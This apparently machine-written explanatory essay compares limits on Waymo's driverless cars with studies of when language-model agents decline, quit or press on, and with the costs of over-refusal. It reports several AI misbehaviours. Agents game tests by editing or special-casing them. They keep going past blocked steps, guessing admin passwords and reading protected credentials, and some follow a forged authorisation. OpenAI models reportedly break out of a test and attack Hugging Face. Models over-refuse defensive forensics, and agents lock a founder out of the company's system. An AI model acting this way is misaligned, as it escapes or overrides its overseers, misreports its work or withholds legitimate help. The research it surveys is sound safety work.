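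### How California enforces the limits

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their domain. It must also describe how a car will react if it ends up outside it anyway. The car might stop by itself, or keep going until it reaches somewhere safe to stop.

A company that wants to add a new type of road, enter a new area or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour has to apply again. It must update its safety case, an evidence-based argument that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. For ordinary cars, it must also complete at least 25,000 test miles in the new domain. That much testing would reveal common problems but could easily miss rare ones. If the cars made no serious mistakes in 25,000 miles, the company could only be 95% confident that such mistakes happen less often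 than about once every 8,300 miles.

### The freeway restrictions of 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi service, began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. SFist (2026) quoted a Bay Area passenger who wrote that his car had driven through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo paused its freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami.

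In June Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars had entered highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported that the company resumed freeway rides in late July, after updating how the cars recognise scenes and choose routes.

The repair did not prevent further incidents. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

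On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in California. The DMV's spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents in May. The DMV called the freeway service an imminent hazard, which under its rules means that severe injury is substantially likely if the regulator waits for an investigation to finish. The DMV could therefore act before anyone had established why the cars kept failing.

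The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Service on city streets continued, at more than half a million trips a week.

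To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). On 18 November, Potter reported that the DMV had given no timeline for a decision.

### Why the DMV closed a whole class of road

The DMV could have asked Waymo to take more care around construction zones, but it had already seen that approach fail. Waymo had paused, recalled its cars, changed the software and returned, and within about three months its cars were driving into closures again.

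More caution would also have depended on recognising closures, the ability that seems to have failed. A car that doesn't recognise a closure has no reason to slow down, ask for help or stop. A rule against entering construction zones would have the same weakness, because a limit is useful only if the system can reliably tell when it is about to cross it. A freeway is marked on the car's map and stays where it is, so the car can tell when it is about to enter one. This is probably the best argument for a limit much wider than the danger itself, though the DMV didn't make it and gave the repeated entries as its reason.

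Under the rules, the DMV could also have cut the number of cars or their hours, but this would have reduced the number of entries without making any single entry less dangerous to the workers inside. The rules also let it require a person in the car, which it did in effect. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel to collect the evidence it needs to return. This avoids the problem Liaw and Plaut describe, in which a system that always abstains never learns whether it could have gone in.

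Refusing was also fairly cheap. Passengers can still travel by city streets, although some trips take longer.

Waymo's safety record is the main evidence against the freeway ban. Potter cites company figures showing that Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo also pointed out that nobody was hurt on US 101 and no car hit anything. If passengers now make their freeway trips with human drivers, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents.

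This argument would be strong against a ban covering every road, but it is much weaker for freeways, because the 82% is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same distance, 10 of them on freeways, and Waymo had 18. If 10 of those 18 were on freeways, its cars would be 91% safer than people on streets and no safer on freeways. These invented numbers are consistent with the overall figure. A crash record also leaves out near misses, and three entries without an injury are far too few to show that driving into a work zone at speed is harmless. A favorable comparison limited to freeway miles, including the risk to road workers, would be a much better reason to lift the ban.

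### The San Francisco power cut

Five months before the first freeway pause, too much caution caused a different problem for Waymo's cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) put the number of affected customers at 130,000. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

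Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm this. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker gives advice and does not take control of the car. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but their requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike" that led to a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

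*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) collects the city's evidence and includes figures that Waymo disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or nearly twice per car on average. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo later told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved stalled cars 62 times (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

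Some of the stoppages held up emergency services:

- A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance that dispatchers had sent out at 5:14 p.m., and it arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city had told driverless-car companies to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m., but at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.
- Firefighters at the substation itself had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews.

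Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on one call, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads.

Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after dispatchers sent firefighters to the substation. Waymo had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Reports to the city about driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

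The city accepts that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, which also disrupted trains and trams. Most of the day's emergency calls were unrelated to Waymo. But the city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before, and it believes busy staff left many more unrecorded.

### When every car asks at once

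Asking a person for help works well if requests arrive at different times. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose each request takes two minutes, so the 70 workers can answer 35 a minute. If each of the 829 cars in the blackout asked once an hour, about 14 requests would arrive every minute and no car would wait long. If all 829 asked at the same moment, the last would wait about 24 minutes for its answer, even if the workers had nothing else to do.

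A shortage of staff may not be the whole explanation. The 1,593 long stoppages averaged only about 2.4 a minute over the eleven hours, which 70 people should have been able to handle. Either there were many more requests than stoppages, or the requests came in bursts, or Waymo managed the queue badly. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the last possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noting that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone would. He also saw pictures of Waymo's cars blocking one another, so a worker might have had to free one car before the next could move.

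Under Chow's rule, the cars should have asked for confirmation less often as the queue grew, because longer delays make asking less worthwhile. A confirmation that takes ten seconds may be worth having at every dark intersection, but one that takes 20 minutes and blocks a street is usually worse than treating the intersection as a four-way stop. Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", when it had far fewer cars to support.

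A single car could not tell whether a dark traffic light was a local fault, but the company could see hundreds go dark at once, which plainly meant a power cut. Someone at Waymo could then have made one decision for the whole fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo's director of product management told city officials the company can now notify all its cars of a regional power cut, so that they don't need to ask for help at dark lights. Whether this is safe depends on how often those requests for confirmation had prevented mistakes, and Waymo's account gives no figure for that.

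### Stopping in the road

The blackout also shows that stopping is not always a safe fallback. Smith argues that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably hasn't reached that condition. California requires companies to explain how a car with a failing system will move a safe distance from traffic, but only "to the extent practicable".

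The definition has another gap, since it refers only to the risk of a crash. A single car stopped at a dark intersection may be very unlikely to hit anything and still keep an ambulance from a patient. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

Since July 2026, California has required driverless car companies to certify that they can answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid it. This lets someone outside the company refuse an environment for the whole fleet, as the city tried to do at 5:32 p.m. on the day of the blackout. However, the deadline applies only to sending the instruction, and a car stuck behind stalled cars can't leave.

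A large earthquake would be a harder test. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would handle one properly. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to rehearse them with the city. If an earthquake also brought down the mobile networks, the cars might not receive a remote worker's advice or an order to leave the area. They would then have to get off the evacuation routes by themselves and find places to stop that hundreds of other cars weren't also heading for.

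## Whether language-model agents decline, quit or press on

People set the limits on where a driverless car may operate, and they can order it out of an area. Many companies give a language-model agent a job and tools without such limits, so the agent has to recognise when to stay out or stop. In experiments published since 2025, most agents carried on too often. Giving agents a clear way to hand the job back changed the behaviour of some models a lot and others very little.

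### Testing restraint without rewarding refusal

An agent that refuses every task would get a perfect score on a test made up only of tasks it should refuse. The AgentAbstain benchmark avoids this by pairing tasks. Liu and colleagues used an automated pipeline to build 263 pairs, each with one task the agent should carry out and one it should not. The two differ in a single detail of the request, the tools or the data. In both versions of one disaster-relief task, the agent must confirm that supplies are available before it requests them, but in the altered version it has no tool for confirming this.

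An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts gets every altered task wrong, and one that always refuses gets every sound task wrong, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability q gets both versions right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. On a simple average over all 526 tasks, each of these three agents would score about 50%.

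None of the 17 models got 60% of the pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. Gemini carried out 90.5% of the tasks it should have done but held back on only 65.4% of the others. Opus carried out 76.5% and held back on 79.0%, and was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. On average, the models carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of the others.

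Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, which leaves a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, they did but didn't say so, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Counting these runs as successes raises the best score to 74.7%, a fairer figure for anyone who mainly wants to prevent damage.

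### Seeing the warning and carrying on

An agent should take more care when a mistake would change something than when the user only wants a report, but the agents in AgentAbstain correctly held back on 58.5% of the altered tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that involved only a report. In one task, the user asked to transfer $5 million from a personal account. GPT-5.1 and two other models read the balance of $4,825.33 and still tried to send the money, and the transfer failed only because the account didn't hold enough.

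In 97 of the pairs, the reason to hold back appears only during the work, when a tool fails, two sources conflict or a new risk emerges. Liu and colleagues examined 1,637 runs of these altered tasks to find when the warning first appeared. Agents failed to hold back in 37.4% of the runs. In 74% of those failures, the agent carried on after a tool had returned the warning, as pilots do in a plan-continuation error. In 3%, the agent acted before it could have seen the warning.

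Liu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail to comply with warnings they are aware of. The evidence supports this only in part, because a warning can appear in a tool's output without the model interpreting it correctly. In one task, location records put a person in two places about 7 kilometres apart within 10 minutes, which is impossible on foot. No model detected the problem, so a stronger tendency to stop would not have helped. Some models relied on a checking tool that compared only the times. In tasks that asked only for a report, "carrying on" also just meant delivering the report without a warning.

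Agents that do stop often stop late, as Luo, Wen and Wang found in *Agentic Abstention*. They tested 13 systems on more than 28,000 tasks in online shopping, command-line work and question answering. Some of the tasks were impossible, for instance because the shop didn't stock the product. Timely recall, the share of impossible tasks in which the agent stops as soon as it could know that it can't succeed, averaged below 40% for every group of models in every setting. In the shopping tasks, the strongest system eventually stopped in 83.2% of cases, but it stopped in time in only 26.7%. Larger models improved more at stopping eventually than at stopping in time.

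An agent that stops late in an online shop wastes a few searches, but in software repair it can do more harm, according to Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Knowing When to Stop*. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 repair tasks that agents could normally complete and adds one of twelve faults, such as making the source code read-only. For each fault, they specified in advance what an agent would need to observe to know how it should respond. They ran eight models a total of 19,371 times, with up to 80 steps per run.

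Six of the faults were persistent barriers that only outside help could remove. In 98.6% of runs, agents had enough evidence to recognise these barriers, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and about a third of the runs continued until the steps ran out. Some agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one such unsafe request in 18% of its runs. Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. An agent that stays in a blocked environment may therefore create risks that weren't there when it entered.

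### Giving agents a way out

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested in *ImpossibleBench* whether agents would hand back a job they couldn't do honestly. They changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. In one set of tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

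The researchers then told the agents to submit a set phrase asking for human intervention if they found an error in the task. Submitting it ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. This option barely hurt the agents' results on the original, solvable tasks, so they weren't simply asking for intervention on every task.

The instructions had already told the agents to stop if they found a faulty test, but the software running them required a fixed number of turns and kept reporting the failed tests. GPT-5 may therefore have needed a working way to stop more than permission to do so. A company that tells its billing agent to stop when in doubt should also check that the surrounding software doesn't prompt the agent to try again when it stops.

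ImpasseBench tests a similar exit against a stronger baseline, in which agents could always end a run and mark their work as unverified. Chen and colleagues added a tool for escalating to a person and told agents to use it for persistent faults they couldn't fix. To call it, agents had to fill in a ticket describing the problem and the help they needed. The table shows the results when agents faced persistent barriers.

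| Behaviour after enough evidence to stop | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended the run within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Used up all 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Because the tool and the instructions were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The effect varied between models. The share of runs in which Kimi K2.5 used up all its steps fell by 73 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-5.6 never ran out of steps even without the tool, but they still stopped sooner with it. Qwen3-Coder 30B sent a ticket in only 19.7% of its runs.

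An exit can also make agents give up too soon. Two of the faults were temporary and would have cleared if the agent had tried again. In ten runs with the tool, agents escalated one of these faults without repairing anything. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of those runs, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

When a model ignores an exit, people can change the software or the environment. Chen and colleagues added a monitor that checked Qwen3-Coder 30B's tool results for patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. When it found one, it reminded the model to review what work was still possible and offered a partly completed ticket. On a new set of tasks, the model escalated in 42.5% of runs with persistent barriers, up from 16.3%. When an escalation triggered an automatic repair of the environment, the model could resume work,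 and its success rate rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its results on tasks without faults hardly changed.

Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing them. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but made agents worse at the ordinary tasks. Restricting permissions can therefore reduce cheating by a model that doesn't use the option to quit, as long as the model still has the access it needs for the job.

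Whoever takes over also needs to know how far the agent got. Chen and colleagues had a language model grade 3,149 tickets. Nearly all fully described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. If the billing agent stopped at call 120, the most important facts in its ticket would be which records it had moved and which of those it had checked.

### Telling agents when to quit

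Agents that can quit may also need instructions on when to do so. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 144 scenarios involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. In each scenario, the user means no harm but leaves out something important. They compared three prompts. The standard one didn't mention quitting, and another let the agent quit at any time. The most detailed one required the agent to quit if, for example, no available action was clearly safe, but not while it could still learn more by taking safe actions.

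In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent assumed the first address was correct. With permission to quit, it recognised the ambiguity but still sent the money to the first address. With the detailed instructions, it stopped and asked the user which address to use.

A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Compared with the standard prompt, the detailed instructions raised safety by 0.39 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission to quit raised safety by only 0.17. The table gives the results for five of the models, first under the standard prompt and then under the detailed instructions.

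| Model | Quit rate with detailed instructions | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.4% | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.3% | 0.86 → 1.15 | 1.07 → 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 12.4% | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because some models hardly ever quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by 0.10, which is still a good trade-off.

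A bigger problem is that the scoring could reward an agent for always quitting. A justified quit earns 3 points for safety and 2 for helpfulness. The benchmark's designers made every scenario risky and unclear, so an agent that quit every time could score close to 3 and 2 if the judge accepted its reasons. That would beat all 12 models under the standard prompt on both measures, whereas the same agent would score zero in AgentAbstain. The study therefore shows that agents can learn from a prompt to quit risky jobs, but it gives little evidence about whether they would also quit sound ones.

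The study by Bonagiri and colleagues also doesn't isolate the effect of quitting, because none of the prompts told the agent to be careful without mentioning quitting. A general safety prompt might have worked just as well. Bonagiri and colleagues accept that quitting is a coarse response and that a clarifying question may be better. GPT-5's results suggest that a capable agent can often be safe without leaving. With the detailed instructions, it quit about a sixth as often as Claude 4 Sonnet but was nearly as safe and much more helpful.

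AgentAbstain also measures how such instructions affect sound tasks. Liu and colleagues reran three models with a strict instruction to check the request, the tools and the results, and to refuse or ask if anything failed the check. Scores on the pairs rose from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but fell from 59.1% to 51.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude correctly abstained more often, but it also wrongly abstained from 40.7% of sound tasks, up from 18.8%.

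Signal detection theory separates an agent's ability to tell the two kinds of task apart from its general willingness to act. Let H be the share of altered tasks on which the agent abstains and F the share of sound tasks on which it does. The measure of discrimination is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If an agent abstains equally often on both kinds of task, d′ is 0. If a prompt makes the agent abstain more on both, H and F rise, but d′ may not change.

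This is roughly what happened to Opus, whose d′ went from 1.73 to 1.77. The instruction made it more reluctant to act but hardly better at choosing when to hold back. Gemini 3 Flash did become better at choosing, with its d′ rising from 1.49 to 1.90. But the researchers knew what kinds of problem were in the benchmark when they wrote the instruction, and it might help less with problems nobody had anticipated.

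Instructions can also come from an agent's own experience. Luo and colleagues used a method called CONVOLVE to turn the records of 20 shopping runs into a short playbook of stopping rules, which they added to the agent's prompt. Timely recall rose from 26.7% to 57.4%, and the share of impossible tasks in which the agent eventually stopped rose from 83.2% to 100%. Lessons from smaller models also helped larger ones. But recall measures only the impossible tasks, so these figures don't show whether the agent also began to abandon purchases it could have made. The researchers also tested the playbook in the same kind of shop it came from. A company that runs many similar migrations could write a playbook from its own records, but rules learned in a shop may be of little use for a first migration.

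### What newer models do

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest models in any of these experiments. Zhang used seven impossible coding tasks from ImpossibleBench and varied the instructions, the tools and what the agents were told about other agents. In some runs, a forged message claimed that a person had authorised the agent to edit the protected tests.

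The agents edited the tests in 3 of 202 valid runs, all after the forged message. GPT-5.6 Sol edited them in two of its seven runs with the forged message and a full set of editing tools. Gemini did so once and reversed the edit on its next turn. Claude Fable 5.1 never edited the tests.

These rates look much better than the 54% for GPT-5, but the conditions were easier. Zhang's agents learned from their first message that they couldn't pass the tests by changing the source code, and could escalate, refuse or stop at any point. GPT-5 had to discover the contradiction and, in the runs with a 54% cheating rate, had no option to exit. The newer models may well be more restrained, but this comparison can't show by how much. With only seven tasks and as few as two valid runs in some conditions, Zhang's study could also miss fairly common behaviour.

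The wording of the instructions strongly affected how the models stopped. With Zhang's own strict instructions and no message about other agents, Claude Fable 5.1 reported the problem to a person in all 13 runs. With ImpossibleBench's instruction to stop if a test is faulty, it reported the problem in none of seven runs. Stopping without a report also leaves the tests intact, but it doesn't alert anyone who can fix the problem. The billing company should therefore tell its agent whom to notify as well as when to stop.

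Zhang also let three agents work on a task together and exchange messages. The agents usually checked one another's claims before acting on them. Teams of three different models identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the earlier evidence that a different model can find some errors that a second copy would miss, although 21 runs per group is a small sample.

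### Leaving a job and withholding one action

These experiments test different kinds of restraint:

| Experiment | What the agent can do | When the reason appears | How the test treats leaving a sound job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Withhold the critical action and refuse or ask | Before the work in 166 pairs, during it in 97 | The agent loses the pair |
| Luo and colleagues | End the task | In the request or during the work | A separate measure records it |
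| Bonagiri and colleagues | Quit the task at any step | At any step | Helpfulness falls, but every scenario is risky |
| Zhong and colleagues | End the run and ask for help | When the agent finds the contradiction | Results on solvable tasks get worse |
| Chen and colleagues | End the run with a ticket | During the work | The repair fails |
| Zhang | Escalate, refuse or stop | In the first message | No sound jobs to leave |

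AgentAbstain mainly tests whether an agent withholds an action. An agent can pass a task by leaving one action undone and explaining why, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent would trust the environment for other actions. The other five studies test whether an agent ends a job. ImpasseBench is the best test of leaving midway, because it records when the agent had enough evidence to stop and what it did afterwards. Zhang's study comes closest to testing whether an agent declines before starting. But each of its tasks contained a real bug that the agent could fix, so fixing the bug and reporting the rest may have been better than refusing.

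None of them tests the decision the billing company's agent faces, in which the request is sound and most commands are routine, but the whole job may be too risky. The agents had to notice a missing detail, a contradiction or a blocked path, but they rarely had to judge whether they were competent in an unfamiliar system. ImpasseBench includes three faults that prevent the agent from testing its work, but the right response there is to continue cautiously in the environment by saving the repair and reporting that it is untested.

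A direct comparison would test the same model on the same long jobs under different rules. In one group, the agent could look at the environment without changing anything and then accept or decline, with no extra checks if it accepted. In another, it would have to accept but could check, ask questions or skip steps. In a third, it could decline, or accept and use any of those precautions. All three groups would need the same general safety instructions, so that a stronger warning in one prompt couldn't explain a difference between them.

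The jobs should come in pairs, as in AgentAbstain, but the two versions should differ in a fact about the whole environment. For example, backups might restore correctly in one version of a billing system and fail in the other. The score should depend on the final state of the records and include penalties for refusing, using staff time and stopping halfway. If the designers set all these penalties at zero, they would favour refusal from the start.

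Such a trial would also have to be large, because disasters are rare. Researchers would need about 2,300 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% and a 2% disaster rate at the usual 5% significance level. That many jobs is manageable, since Chen and colleagues completed more than 19,000 runs, but at 200 commands per job, each group would require 460,000 commands.

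## What refusing too much costs, and how developers set the balance

Most of the jobs people give an AI system are harmless, so even an accurate filter can block more harmless jobs than harmful ones. A filter is a program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Developers also train models to refuse some jobs themselves.

Suppose 1 job in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches every harmful job but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others. Out of a million jobs, it blocks 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 good ones, or ten good jobs for each harmful one. In general, let u be the share of jobs that are harmful, k the share of those that the filter catches, and w the share of good jobs that it wrongly blocks. The number of false refusals for each catch is:

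(1 − u)w / (uk)

A field with more harmful jobs doesn't necessarily have a better ratio of good jobs wrongly blocked to harmful jobs. In cybersecurity, 1 job in 100 might be harmful, but attackers and defenders ask for much the same things, so the filter might wrongly block 10% of the good jobs. The ratio would again be about ten to one.

A filter that wrongly refuses ten good jobs for every harmful one it stops can still do more good than harm. Suppose a harmful job does 10,000 units of damage and a good one provides 100 units of benefit, the same figures as for the disaster and the finished migration in the billing example. The ten false refusals lose 1,000 units, while stopping the harmful job prevents 10,000. But if each false refusal also does 1,000 units of harm, because the old database is likely to fail, the ten lose 11,000 and the filter does more harm than good. The filter also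 prevents less damage if attackers can switch tools. If half of those it blocks do the same damage with another tool, each catch prevents only 5,000 units on average.

### Filters that check every step

Many filters check each message or tool call separately, so their errors add up over a long job. If each of the billing agent's 200 calls has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. In nearly nine out of ten jobs with a false alarm, the first would come after the twentieth call, when the agent may already have moved some of the records. To limit false alarms to 0.1% of jobs, the filter could wrongly block only about 1 call in 200,000.

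In practice, false alarms aren't independent. A filter that reacts to a particular column name will react every time that name comes up, so some jobs would set it off repeatedly and others never would. The company could check whether its job is one of these by running the filter on the migration plan and a sample of records before the first command, when a false alarm does little harm.

### Measuring false refusal

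XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, was an early test of false refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a running Python process. Another 200 prompts are unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Llama 2, running with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

In 2024 Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, a much larger test with about 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They used language models to write the prompts. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts in a separate set also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

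Both tests collect prompts that are likely to confuse a model, so refusal rates on them are far higher than in ordinary use. An average over ordinary use, however, can hide frequent refusals within a small group. If 1% of all requests come from security staff, and a model refuses 10% of those and none of the rest, its overall refusal rate is only 0.1%. Small tests also can't establish low refusal rates. A model that answers all 250 of XSTest's safe prompts could still have a true refusal rate of about 1.2% on prompts of that kind.

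Developers report refusal rates in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, but a rate for single requests doesn't show how often an agent turns down a whole job. In AgentAbstain, Claude Opus 4.7 held back on 18.8% of the tasks it should have carried out.

The way researchers present the prompts can also distort the results. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a run of refusals on the ambiguous prompts. Gupta had given each model the prompts in a single thread, and a second analysis, with a fresh session for each prompt and three repetitions, showed that the thread had caused the run of refusals.

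Gupta's correction makes the comparison between models fairer, but the first result may still matter for agents. The billing agent's 200 calls belong to one session, so an early refusal might make later ones more likely. A developer who tests every prompt in a fresh session would miss this effect.

The models in Gupta's study more often made the opposite mistake of answering when they should not have. In the first analysis, every prompt called for a question, a refusal or a handover, but the models gave a substantive answer to between 58.0% and 98.8% of them. Telling the models to ask for clarification lowered this rate in only one of the four. The second analysis confirmed that the problem was widespread.

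### An investigation that the models refused

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

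When Hugging Face tried to use AI to investigate the breach, its main cloud model refused the forensic request, according to *The Safety Penalty*, a post from Cisco's security research group, Talos. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. The switch delayed the company's response. Antipov, citing the official account of the incident, reports that Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated taking an exploit apart almost like using one. GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines, then helped the staff reconstruct the attack.

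Neither account gives the length of the delay, so the harm from the refusals is hard to estimate. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to cope, because its business is hosting open-weight models. A company without that expertise might have had to do the analysis by hand.

David Bianco, who wrote the post, calls this friction the "safety penalty". Each refusal sends an analyst back to manual work, while an attacker can choose a model that doesn't refuse. In a later Cisco Talos post, *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, he adds that refusals can halt an automated investigation, and that calling in a person may give the attacker time to finish. Doing nothing is therefore a poor fallback for an agent investigating a live attack, because the intruder carries on.

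The models seem to have reacted to the content of the requests rather than the environment. Malicious code looks the same whether an attacker is about to run it or a victim is trying to understand it. Antipov mentions separate research in which models refused requests containing sensitive terms noticeably more often, even when the tasks were legitimate and defensive.

Bianco advises security teams to start by measuring how often their models refuse. This is sensible, but the raw figure includes justified refusals. In this section's first worked example, the filter blocks about 1,100 jobs in a million, and a person would have to review them to find that 100 were harmful. A team should also count refusals per job and record how long each refusal delayed the work and who finished it.

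### Agents that locked out a user

In November 2026, a group of AI agents locked one of a startup's founders out of the company's AI system. The main account comes from a cofounder who posts as simeon_c. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (2026), by an outside commentator, hadad, says the lock-out lasted more than 24 hours.

simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, blames safeguards against misuse. Developers train models to resist people who try again and again to talk them into helping with an attack. In simeon_c's view, this makes the models paranoid about anything close to a forbidden subject, including ordinary work by the people they are supposed to serve.

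A cofounder can reliably report the lock-out but can't observe why the agents did it. One incident also can't rule out other causes, such as a badly worded instruction or agents reinforcing one another's mistakes. simeon_c proposes a test in which researchers give models a series of tasks, ranging from unrelated to cybersecurity to very close to it, and measure how often the models act against the user. If the theory is right, the rate should rise steeply for the tasks closest to cybersecurity.

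Whatever the cause, locking a user out is very different from refusing a job, because the agent uses its permissions against the person it works for instead of ceasing to use them in that environment.

Suppose the billing agent suspects that someone is using the migration to steal customer records. It can stop, explain its suspicion and give up its own credentials. The old database still works, and an engineer can investigate or do the migration by hand. If the agent instead cancels the staff's credentials, it makes a bigger change than most of the 200 commands would have made, and one that nobody approved. One way to distinguish refusing from interfering is to ask whether the user can still do everything they could before assigning the job. An agent that stops at call 120 may also fail this test, but the harm then comes from unfinished work, and a careful handover can reduce it.

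hadad gives two other examples of what the post calls destructive refusal. In one, an agent leaves notes in shared memory files to prevent other copies of itself from finishing the task. In the other, a safeguard reacts to an attack by handing the work to a weaker model that is easier to attack.

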